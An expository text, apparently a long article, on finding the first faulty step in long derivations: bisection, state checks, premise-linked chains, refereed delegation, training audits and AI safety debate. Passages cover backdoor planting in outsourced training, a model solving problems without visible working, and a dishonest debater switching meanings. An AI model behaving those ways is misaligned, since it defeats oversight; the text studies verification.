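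The checker can sometimes get around fixed errors by checking different states instead of the same one repeatedly. To test whether the fault comes before step 512, it could check the balances after steps 504, 508, 512, 516 and 520 and take a majority vote. This works if the mistakes at those states are unrelated, but it locates the fault only approximately, because the fault might lie between steps 504 and 520.

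*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) uses a related idea to search a list when repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. It groups neighbouring items and searches for the right group. Its guarantee is for very long lists. With a 10% error rate, the constants in its construction lead to groups of at least 11,250 items, more than ten times the length of the whole account.

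*Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) extends the kind of backtracking search that Feige and colleagues used to correlated errors, as long as the error probabilities stay within a certain bound. But no number of state checks can distinguish two possible fault locations, such as steps 700 and 718, if the checker would give the same verdict on every state in either case.

A different kind of check can still reveal that the search has missed the fault. For example, if the search reports step 718, a step check might show that this step is valid. The checker could then work backward one step at a time and would reach step 700 on the nineteenth step check, counting the check of step 718.

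## When an intermediate state can be checked

Bisection needs only ten state checks to find one fault among 1,024 steps, but many derivations have no states that a checker can test, and in others each test costs too much. Bisection works, and saves effort, if four things are true:

1. The state contains everything that later steps use.
2. Someone has written the state down, or the checker can demand it.
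3. There is a fact about whether the state is correct.
4. Checking the state costs less than redoing the steps that led to it.

### What the state has to contain

Suppose the bank charges a fee of 10 on every withdrawal after the hundredth. The bookkeeper keeps a count of withdrawals in the margin but forgets to count the one at step 300. The balances stay correct until step 700, which is the 101st withdrawal. The count in the margin is then only 100, so the bookkeeper enters no fee, and every balance from then on is 10 too high.

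A checker who tests only the balances will end the search at step 700. But step 700 is valid, because by the count it was the hundredth withdrawal, and no fee is due on the hundredth. Bisection finds a faulty step because a valid step can't turn a good state into a bad one, but here that is true only if the state includes the count. A checker who tests both the balance and the count will find that the state goes bad at step 300.

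In written reasoning, the parts of the state that are easy to forget include units, definitions and restrictions such as "x is not zero". In the logic puzzle that Li and colleagues describe, the easily forgotten part would be the assumption behind the case the model was working on.

### States that nobody wrote down

An account shows its balance on every line. A computer program doesn't usually print its whole memory after each operation, but the checker can rerun it, stop at step 512 and save the memory. A mathematical proof is less convenient, because the checker has to collect the results still in use from the preceding pages. The checker can ask the author for a list, but it may omit something the author relied on without noticing.

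The same problem arises when a checker asks a language model to summarize its reasoning so far, because the summary is new text and may differ from the reasoning the model actually used. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) maps how the steps of a model's reasoning depend on each other, and explicitly treats the map as part of the model's output, not as a record of hidden reasoning.

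Sometimes there are no written intermediate states to check. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

### Correct by what standard?

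The entries in an account determine what the balance should be. In other derivations, the checker first has to decide what "correct" means.

Suppose a solver goes from x = 3 to x² = 9 and then to x = −3. If each line only has to follow from the one before, squaring is valid and the last step is at fault. If the solver claimed that all the lines were equivalent, the squaring is at fault, because x² = 9 also has the solution x = −3. A checker has to choose one of these standards before searching, since each leads to a different step.

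Proofs by contradiction are harder to bisect. To prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a writer assumes that it equals a fraction in lowest terms and derives something impossible. Every state includes that false assumption, so a checker who asks whether the state is true will reject the argument from its first line. Asking whether the state follows from the assumption doesn't help either, because in ordinary logic everything follows from an impossible assumption, including the result of a miscalculation. The checker needs step checks to find the mistake.

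An intermediate claim in a legal opinion might be that a clause is ambiguous. Two competent lawyers can disagree about that, even after rereading the contract. The checker could have one lawyer judge every state, but the search would then find a step where that lawyer stopped agreeing, and that step is not necessarily a mistake.

Some steps make no claim, so there is nothing in them to confirm or refute. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find errors in a model's reasoning. For this reason, the tool sets aside sentences such as "Let us consider this approach" before it looks for errors.

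### What a state check costs

Even when the other three conditions allow a checker to bisect, doing so is worthwhile only if checking an intermediate state takes little enough work. The original account, with its single error at step 700, meets those three conditions whether or not the checker has a bank statement, but the amount of work differs enormously between the two cases.

| How the checker looks for the slip at step 700 | Work |
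|---|---|
| Bisects, looking up each balance on a bank statement | 10 look-ups |
| Reads forward from step 1 and stops at the slip | 700 additions |
| Bisects, redoing the additions since the last good balance and keeping the results | 768 additions |
| Bisects in the same way without keeping the results | 1,023 additions |
| Bisects, redoing the additions from step 1 each time | 6,777 additions |

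The total of 1,023 is 512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1, and it doesn't depend on where the slip is. Without a bank statement, the checker has to redo step 700 to work out the balance after step 768, and could have noticed the slip while redoing that step.

If every state check costs the same and the fault is equally likely to be at any step, the break-even point is easy to calculate:

```
c = cost of one state check
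s = cost of one step check
n = number of steps

bisection costs         c × log2(n)
reading forward costs   about s × n/2 on average

bisection is cheaper on average if
  c/s  <  n / (2 × log2(n))
```

For 1,024 steps, bisection takes less work on average than random step sampling if a state check takes less work than about 51 step checks. The limit is about 25,000 step checks for a million steps, but only about three for 32 steps. Bisection therefore suits long derivations, as long as state checks don't take more work as the derivation grows.

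A state check often takes more work the further the state is from the last good one. Suppose it always takes a fixed fraction of the work of rereading the steps in between. For a derivation of n steps, bisection then takes that fraction of the work of n − 1 step checks, while reading forward takes about n/2 step checks. Bisection therefore takes less work only if the fraction is below about a half, however long the derivation is.

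The checker can also bisect for a while and then check the remaining steps one by one. Halving a stretch of L steps takes one state check and saves about L/4 step checks on average, so it reduces the average work as long as L is greater than 4c/s, where c is the work of one state check and s is the work of one step check. The table gives the average work for 1,024 steps, measured in step checks.

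| Cost of one state check | Reading forward | Bisecting to the end | Bisecting, then reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 512 | 50 | 38 (6 halvings, then up to 16 steps) |
| 20 | 512 | 200 | 112 (4 halvings, then up to 64 steps) |
| 100 | 512 | 1,000 | 328 (2 halvings, then up to 256 steps) |
| 300 | 512 | 3,000 | 512 (no halvings) |

Even if checking a state takes as much work as checking 100 steps, it is worth doing twice. Many real cases are similar. For example, if a bank sends statements only once a month, the checker can use them to find the month containing the error quickly, then read that month's entries one by one.

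The less work it takes to check each step, the less there is to gain from bisection. A fully machine-checked proof needs neither bisection nor random sampling to establish that it is valid. For example, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Lean's kernel, the program that checks each inference, accepted all 175,187 modules of the November 2026 proof.

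### Where cheap state checks come from

A quick state check needs information from outside the prefix. For an account, the bank provides it. In a chain of equations, the wrong answer itself can provide it. Here a solver slipped at line 3 and got x = 7, when the right answer is 11.

| Line | Equation | Left and right sides when x = 7 | Does 7 satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3(x − 2) + 4 = 2x + 9 | 19 and 23 | no |
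| 1 | 3x − 6 + 4 = 2x + 9 | 19 and 23 | no |
| 2 | 3x − 2 = 2x + 9 | 19 and 23 | no |
| 3 | 3x = 2x + 7 | 21 and 21 | yes |
| 4 | x = 7 | 7 and 7 | yes |

The checker can bisect without knowing the right answer by substituting the wrong answer into lines of the derivation, because it satisfies every line after the slip and none before it. Substituting into line 500 takes about as much work as substituting into line 2. The test works only if the lines are meant to be equivalent, so it would identify the squaring in the earlier example as the faulty step.

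Another way to check a model's partial solution is to have a model complete it several times and see how often it reaches the right answer. When two parties disagree about a computation, a referee can compare the machine states they committed to without knowing which is right.

The table compares six kinds of derivation.

| Derivation | What the state includes | Is it written down? | Is there a fact about it? | Is it cheaper to check than to redo? |
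|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of a computer program | Memory contents and the position in the program | The checker can rerun the program and save it | Yes, if the program and its inputs are fixed | Only with a second record to compare |
| Account | The balance, plus any counts that affect later entries | Yes | Yes | Yes with a bank statement, otherwise no |
| Chain of equivalent equations | The current equation and its restrictions | Usually, though solvers often omit restrictions | Yes | Yes, by substitution |
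| Proof built from lemmas | Every lemma still in use, with its assumptions | Usually | Yes, but a true lemma may have a bad proof | Sometimes, if a counterexample is easy to find |
| Legal or empirical argument | The evidence, the interpretations and the objections still open | In part | Often disputed | Rarely |
| Log of an AI agent's actions | The agent's notes and the files, websites and accounts it has changed | In part | Sometimes, if the task has clear requirements | Yes if saved copies and automatic tests exist |

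Lemmas vary widely in how easily they can be checked. A false claim about all whole numbers may fail at n = 4, and a checker who tries small cases will find the counterexample in a minute. If the small cases all work, the checker still doesn't know whether the lemma is true, and proving it independently could be harder than reading the author's proof.

An agent's log may not record the whole state. If the agent overwrites a file at step 40 and opens it at step 90, the log may show the command but not what the file used to contain. Someone who saved copies of the files along the way can test them. Without those copies, they may have to run the task again, and the websites the agent visited may have changed since.

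### Derivations that branch

Most arguments branch, unlike an account, where each line follows from the one before. A lemma on page 2 may go unused until page 9, and some steps lead nowhere. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) therefore treats a model's written reasoning as a graph that links each step to the steps it supports. The links can't form a loop, because the model can use only the prompt and what it has already written.

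To test the state at some point in a graph, the checker has to test every live premise, meaning every earlier result that a later step still uses. The number of live premises depends on the order in which the steps are written. Suppose an accountant works out the yearly spending of each of eight departments, then adds the figures in pairs until one total is left. That takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps.

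| Order of writing | Live premises after step 7 |
|---|---|
| All eight departments first, then the sums | Seven department figures |
| Each sum as soon as its two figures are ready | One figure, the total for the first four departments |

The calculation is the same in both cases. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) similarly describes a language model's written chain as a projection of an underlying structure that could also appear in other forms. The midpoint of the text may therefore be a bad place to test. If seven figures need checking there, the work is about seven times that of checking one, and if each verdict is independently 90% reliable, all seven will be right only 48% of the time.

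If the checker knows which steps each claim depends on, checking one claim at a time is enough. The total for the first four departments depends on six earlier steps in either order. If the total is wrong, there is a fault in one of those six steps or in the addition itself. If it is right, and no errors have cancelled out, the checker can move on to the other eight steps. Shapiro's divide-and-query debugging strategy works in much the same way.

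This doesn't help if a conclusion rests directly on 1,000 separate findings. Confirming one finding clears only that finding, so the checker may have to test nearly all of them. Reasoning that fails may often have this structure. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), incorrect reasoning tended to contain steps that merged many earlier results at once, whereas correct reasoning tended to combine them gradually. This correlation doesn't show that merging caused the failures. But a merge is a risky place for a mistake. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* points out that one wrong link there can spoil the final answer.

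Even with the links marked, a true claim that rests on a bad argument will pass a state check. For example, a derivation might conclude that n² + n is even for every whole number n because it is even for 1, 2 and 3. The conclusion is true, but three cases don't prove it. A checker who needs a valid argument, not just a right answer, also has to check the inferences.

### Premise-linked chains

Written reasoning rarely marks the links between its steps. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether language models could add these links to solutions to math problems, and whether the links then made errors easier to find. The problems came from four collections and ranged from grade-school to competition level. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the solutions, only some of which reached the right answer. To get more faulty solutions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct ones and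 adjust the later steps to match.

A stronger model, o1-preview, labelled the premises and errors in each solution. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the premise labels in four and with the error labels in five.

A model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises, the earlier steps it depends on. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises. Finally, the procedure follows the links from steps to their premises and marks any step that is valid but depends on a faulty premise as an accumulation error.

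The three models that were best at finding premises recovered between 89% and 98% of them, depending on the model and the collection. Between 14% and 31% of the premises they listed were unnecessary. Listing an unnecessary premise is less serious than missing a necessary one, because it only gives the checker more to read, whereas a missing premise can make a valid step look unsupported.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o then found 99% of the premises, up from 94%, but only 75% of the premises it listed were right, down from 89%. It often listed steps that mattered only indirectly. This approach would be impractical for long derivations, since 1,024 steps form about 524,000 pairs.

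The next table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in grade-school solutions with wrong final answers. "Premises only" means the premises the model itself had identified.

| Model | What it read | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Everything so far | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Everything so far | 96% | 48% | 13% |
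| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The improvement was largest for accumulation errors, partly because the design no longer required the models to recognize these errors themselves once they had found the faulty premise and the links. The improvement on native errors was smaller but matters more to someone looking for the first faulty step.

The links also led to more false alarms. Llama 3.1 70B mislabelled 11% of correct steps, up from 3%. On competition problems with correct final answers, its accuracy fell from 96% to 78%. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

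Inserted mistakes were easier to find than those that arose naturally. Given only the premises, GPT-4o correctly labelled 87% of steps in grade-school solutions with inserted errors, but 65% in solutions with natural errors. A checker tested only on inserted errors may therefore look better than it is.

These solutions are too short to show whether links would help in a long search. The 1,370 linked chains averaged 7.3 steps, and the longest line of dependencies in each averaged six, so most chains were nearly linear. By the break-even rule, bisecting a chain of that length would save work only if a state check took less than about 1.3 times as much work as a step check.

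Chen, Sritharan and colleagues use the same linking method in their tool, designed for reasoning with dozens of steps to more than a hundred. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself, branched or revised earlier steps. Models may also miss more links in such reasoning than they did in seven-step solutions. A checker who traces a wrong result back through its premises won't reach the faulty step if the link to it is missing.

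## Refereed games for settling a dispute between two computations

Without a bank statement, a checker who bisects an account has to redo about as many additions as the account contains. A second bookkeeper can do that work instead. If two bookkeepers keep the same account separately and reach different totals, the checker can ask both for the balance after step 512 and see whether the figures match, without needing to know which is right.

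Refereed delegation applies this idea to computer programs. A client with little computing power gives the same program and input to two or more servers. The client assumes that at least one server is honest, but doesn't know which. If the servers all return the same answer, the client accepts it. Otherwise a referee, who can be the client, has to decide which answer to accept without running the whole program.

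### From refereed games to cloud computing

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced refereed games as a theoretical model. Two provers with unlimited computing power argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question before a verifier with little computing power, and the prover who is right follows the rules. According to Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Feige and Kilian later showed that one round of questions lets the verifier settle exactly the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, while a polynomial number of rounds lets it settle exactly those solvable in exponential time.

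*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a protocol for real servers, which have limited computing power and can only run ordinary programs. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the program's running time. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that handled Windows programs on live cloud servers. Teutsch and Reitwießner independently discovered essentially the same game, presented in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017). They designed it for Ethereum, a network whose members can jointly check only very small computations.

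### How the protocol works

A program's state includes everything in its memory, which can be many gigabytes, so the servers send commitments instead of states. Each server computes a hash of each word in its memory, a short value that in practice no one can reproduce from different data. It then hashes these values in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value, the root, is left. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the root commits the server to its entire memory.

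The tree also lets a server prove what a single word contains without sending the rest of the memory. The server sends the word and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the referee hashes them together and checks that the result matches the root. For a memory of a billion words, the server sends 30 hashes.

The referee then runs this search on a program with n steps:

```
agree  = 0     (both servers start from the same state)
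differ = n     (their final commitments do not match)
while differ - agree is more than 1:
    mid = the whole number halfway between agree and differ
    ask both servers for their commitment to state mid
    if the commitments match:  agree  = mid
    otherwise:                 differ = mid
ask for the words that step "differ" uses, with their hashes
run that one step
reject any server whose commitment does not match the result
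```

Suppose a program starts with 7. At each of 16 steps, it multiplies the number by 3 and keeps the last two digits. Server A runs it honestly and gets 47. Server B gets 77. B's values are wrong in states 3 to 5, right in states 6 to 10 and wrong from state 11 onward.

| State compared | Server A | Server B | Result | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 27 | match | 9–16 |
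| 12 | 87 | 17 | differ | 9–12 |
| 10 | 43 | 43 | match | 11–12 |
| 11 | 29 | 39 | differ | 11 |

Both servers accept 43 as the value after step 10. The referee multiplies it by 3, gets 129, keeps 29 and rejects server B. Each server has sent five values, including its final answer, and the referee has done one multiplication.

The messages stay small even for much longer programs. A dispute over a trillion steps takes 40 rounds, and with 32-byte hashes each server sends a total of 1,280 bytes of intermediate commitments. If the disputed step uses four words from a billion-word memory, proving their contents takes about four kilobytes more. The referee never needs the full memory because, as *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, one instruction reads and writes only a fixed number of words, and the referee can work out the new root from those words and their hashes.

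The servers do more work because they have to rebuild the intermediate states. If they restart from the last matching state each time, the rebuilding takes at most about one extra run of the program.

Sending more commitments at once reduces the number of rounds. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's version, one party posts commitments to evenly spaced states and the other names the first that differs from its own. With 100 commitments per round, a trillion-step dispute takes six rounds instead of 40, but the first party has to send about 19 kilobytes of hashes. A party that doesn't reply in time loses, since otherwise a liar could stall forever.

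### Why comparing states is enough

In a refereed game, the referee compares hashes of the two computations' states instead of checking whether a state is correct, as ordinary bisection does. Comparing two hashes takes the same effort however large the state is, and it requires no judgement that could send the search into the wrong half.

The comparisons work because the honest server, A, has only correct states, so server B's state is also correct wherever it matches A's. If they match at state 10 and differ at state 11, B must have given a false result for step 11, because the program allows only one result for that step.

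As in ordinary bisection, the search may not find the first faulty step. In the example, the referee never discovered that B also went wrong at step 3. That error would matter to someone repairing B's calculation, but the client only has to choose between two answers, and one false step is enough to reject B's.

B can't avoid detection by changing its claims during the search. If it sends a false value for state 8, the search moves to the first half and ends at a false step there. If it sends the true value, the search moves to the second half, which must contain a false step because B still has to get from a correct state to its false final answer.

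This argument requires every step to have exactly one right result. Debate protocols adapt the method to steps that need human judgement.

Catching one prover in a lie can also settle disputes that aren't about long computations. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider someone choosing the more accurate of two prediction models, where finding each true value may require an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers report the values. If their reports differ, the person checks one disputed value and then relies on the prover who got it right. One experiment can therefore be enough if one prover is honest.

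### When everyone agrees or nobody checks

If all the servers collude, they can return the same false answer and no dispute will begin. Two servers with the same software fault can do this by accident. If all the servers are dishonest but give different answers, the referee will expose every server except one and accept that server's wrong answer, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verde*.

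Some systems hire only one server and let anyone challenge its answer. These systems catch errors only if someone else also runs the computation. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to expect anyone to keep doing this for free. Paying people to check doesn't guarantee that they will check carefully, and paying them only when they find an error gives them little reason to look if errors are rare.

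Their system, TrueBit, therefore forces servers to submit a wrong answer about once every 1,000 tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. If checking a task costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000 to cover the cost of the checks that find nothing. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would pay a surcharge of 5 to 50 times the cost of the task.

### Verde: finding the training step, then the operator

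Companies often pay others to train their neural networks. Even one training step can be too much work for a referee, so Verde narrows a dispute in two phases.

The first phase finds the training step where the trainers' results first differ. Each trainer saves the state at, for example, 20 points and sends the hashes to the referee, who finds the first mismatch. The trainers then rerun the training between that point and the one before it, save more closely spaced states and send new hashes, until only one step is left. Arun and colleagues send up to 100 hashes in one message instead of halving the interval each time, because this is quicker.

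With 20 saved states at each level, a trainer has to rerun less than 6% of the training. For a model with eight billion parameters, storing the parameters at those points takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 at each level, the trainer has to rerun less than 1.1% but needs a few terabytes of storage.

The second phase narrows the dispute from the training step to the first operator within it on which the trainers differ. An operator is a single operation on arrays of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication. Each trainer lists the operators it ran, with hashes of their inputs and outputs.

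If the trainers ran different operations, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting state or to an earlier operator on which they agreed. The referee has to run the operator only if the trainers agree on the inputs but not on the output. Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing power and communication needed to rerun the whole training step.

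### Honest computers that disagree

Two honest trainers may get slightly different results because computers round their sums. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Different graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in different orders, and a tiny difference in the result produces a different hash, so the referee could reject an honest trainer.

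Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of operations so that different GPUs get identical results. Fixing the order slows the computation because it limits how much work a GPU can do in parallel. They compared RepOps with standard software.

| Model | GPU | Task | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | Training | 312% |
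| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | Training | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | Training | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | Fine-tuning | 126% |

Even with two trainers and this slowdown, Arun and colleagues estimate that the total computation is less than ten times that of one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that a single server ran the program correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run, but it wouldn't require a second server.

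RepOps originally gave reproducible results only when each trainer used a single GPU, which is not enough to train a large model. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports an entire training run in which every operation is reproducible bit for bit, however the cluster is arranged. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with a published hash. The matrix multiplications were several times slower than with standard software.

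### TAO: allowing for small differences

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) allow for differences between honest results by giving each operator a tolerance. They ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, recorded how far apart each operator's results were, and set the operator's tolerance at three times the largest differences they saw.

A provider runs the model and commits to the result. A challenger who reruns the model and finds a difference beyond the tolerance can open a dispute. The provider divides the list of operators into sections, and the challenger chooses the first section whose output is outside the tolerance. They repeat this within the chosen section until one operator is left.

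The first check on that operator calculates how much error rounding could theoretically cause and rejects any result with a larger error. If the result passes, a committee can rerun the operator and vote on whether the result is within the much tighter measured tolerance.

When nobody objects, the system adds about 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Across four models, settling a dispute by halving took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation needed to run the model once.

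Tolerances weaken the guarantee. If states have to match exactly, a false answer requires at least one false step, but with tolerances a cheat can reach a false answer by adding a small error at each of several thousand operators and staying within the limit every time.

Yao and colleagues tested this by using optimization to search for the most damaging errors within the limits. Under the measured tolerances, none of the attacks on three models changed the prediction to the one the attacker wanted, and the system raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. Under the looser theoretical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out better attacks. The committee vote also requires an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than one honest server.

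### Rerunning randomly chosen parts

A client with only one provider and no challenger can rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the computation. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does this for fine-tuning language models. As in the scheme by Nguyen and colleagues, the provider commits to its records before an auditor draws steps at random. The provider saves the complete state only every few steps, so the auditor reruns each drawn step from the last state saved before it. That state includes the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, because the model's parameters alone don't determine the next step.

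In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three falsifications in a training run of 100 steps: a false measure of the model's error at step 19, a false figure for the size of an update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps and rejected the run when it reached step 35. By then it had worked for 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

The false figure at step 35 did not change the model. Two trainers with identical final models have nothing to dispute, so the false figure would never have started a refereed game over those models. Random reruns can therefore catch false records that a refereed game would miss.

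But like any random sample, they are likely to miss a single altered step. Ten draws from 200 steps have a 5% chance of including it. The chance of catching the provider can be higher, because the auditor also reruns the steps between the saved state and the step it drew.

Altering a single segment can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Nguyen and colleagues' ten random checks would have caught one altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time in the training runs they tested. They also point out that a dishonest scientist could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. To prevent this, the verifier has to confirm that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends with the submitted model.

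The auditor can check steps with unusual records first, but this doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks to give at least a 90% chance of drawing an altered step. Checking unusual steps first cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% for skipped updates, whose records looked ordinary. The provider also writes the records, so it could make altered steps look normal. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the verifier reruns the steps that changed the model most, so a cheat who knows the rule can try to keep the changes from altered steps small. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the verifier uses its own secret to choose the parts at random.

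The table compares the two approaches for a training run of 200 steps in which arithmetic is exactly reproducible and every alteration changes the final model. The count for random reruns includes only the steps the auditor draws.

| Steps the provider altered | Ten random reruns | Refereed game with an honest rival | Refereed game without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% chance of detection | Certain | None |
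| 20 | 66% chance of detection | Certain | None |
| All 200 | Certain | Certain | None |

With an honest rival, halving takes eight comparisons to find an altered step, but the rival must do the whole training run even if nobody cheats. Random reruns avoid this second full run, but the client or auditor needs enough computing power to rerun parts of the training.

A low chance of detection may still deter a provider who cheats to save money. Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits and require providers to put down a deposit. If cheating saves $100 and the provider has a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty of more than $2,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. But that penalty won't deter someone who would pay more than $2,000 to plant a backdoor.

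## Debate protocols that split a computation in half

At the end of a refereed game, the referee runs one step of a program. But there are steps that no computer program can settle, such as deciding whether a customer's complaint is about safety. Debate protocols leave those steps to a person.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't check directly. Two systems receive the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more information that was true and useful, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

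The debaters don't have to cover every argument. Suppose A recommends Alaska for a holiday and B recommends Bali. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and B replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If A has no answer, the judge can decide for B without comparing everything else about the two places.

Debaters can find an error in a long calculation by repeatedly halving it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose debater A claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. In each round, A splits its count between the two halves of the range, and debater B disputes the count for one half.

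| Range in dispute | A's count | A's split | True split | B disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 51 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 51 is not prime, since it equals 3 × 17.

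With perfect play, debates can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so would take exponential time. But B has to know the true counts to choose the right half, so this result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement for the honest debater in 2023. They call their version doubly-efficient debate, because the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the referee does far less.

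### Naming the middle state

Suppose a program goes through 1,024 complaints, asks whether each is about safety and keeps a running total. A black box that stands for human judgement answers the questions. The right total is 299, but A claims 300 because it wrongly counted complaint 700. The debate then proceeds as follows:

```
left  = the starting state
right = the final state that A claims
while left and right are more than one step apart:
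    A states the state halfway between them
    B says which half A has wrong
    that half becomes the new stretch from left to right
the referee checks that every state A named is a valid one
the referee checks the one remaining step,
    asking a person if it needs a judgement
```

After ten rounds, the dispute is about complaint 700, where A's total rose from 204 to 205. The referee asks a person to read only that one of the 1,024 complaints and say whether it is about safety.

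Only A reports states, unlike in a refereed game, and B only chooses a half. If A's claim about a stretch of the computation is false, at least one half contains a false step, so an honest B can always choose correctly. B loses whichever half it picks if A has told the truth throughout, because both halves are then correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives the cost of this protocol:

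```
T = number of steps in the computation
S = size of its state

work for each honest debater   O(T log T)
work for the referee           O(S log T)
questions to a person          O(1)
```

O(T log T) means the work grows at most in proportion to T log T, and O(1) means the number of questions stays below a fixed limit however long the computation is. A has to run the program once. B reruns shorter and shorter stretches, which add up to at most about two full runs. The referee reads about log2(T) states of size S.

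The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Such an opponent could find two different states with the same hash, which is one reason to have A send whole states instead of the hashes used in refereed games.

The referee has little to read in the complaints example because each state is just a position in the list and a running total. In a contract, a late clause may rely on any earlier one, so the state can include nearly the whole text. Reading ten such states would take more work than reading the contract once.

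### Pointing at the faulty step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 5.3 avoids this problem by dropping the halving:

1. A writes out every step of the computation.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier steps that it relies on.
3. The referee reads only those steps and checks the one B named, asking a person if necessary.

The debaters' work is still O(T log T), and the number of questions to a person is still fixed. The referee's work falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of one question to a person, and no longer depends on the size of the state.

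Halving is unnecessary here because B already knows where the fault is. B had to redo the computation to choose the right half each time, and its ten choices together identified step 700. B could have named that step in one message instead. Halving is still useful if A's full transcript is too long to write out.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how few bits the judge has to read. For a computation made of simple logic gates, A writes down the value of every gate and B names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs, a total of log2(number of gates) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. This analysis again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

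Naming the first faulty step also limits what B can say later. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which a critic names one lemma as the first mistake. If the other side replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, the critic can't then attack that theorem, because it has already accepted everything before the lemma.

### Stopping a debater from changing its story

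Pointing works only if A can't revise the transcript after B has replied. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, such a commitment made the judge more accurate. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 74.4% if the liar could switch digits during the game, and to 88.9% if the liar had to name one digit in advance.

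When a debate is held in ordinary language, a debater can change its story without appearing to. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe 2019 debates between people about tricky physics questions. The dishonest debater often used a phrase with two meanings, such as "the iceberg's displacement", which might or might not include a bubble of air in the ice. After the opponent attacked, the dishonest debater chose whichever meaning was safer.

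The same trick works when counting primes. There are four primes up to 10, but suppose A claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If B attacks the count of two, A can say that "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If B objects that this counts 5 twice, A can say that "between" excludes 5.

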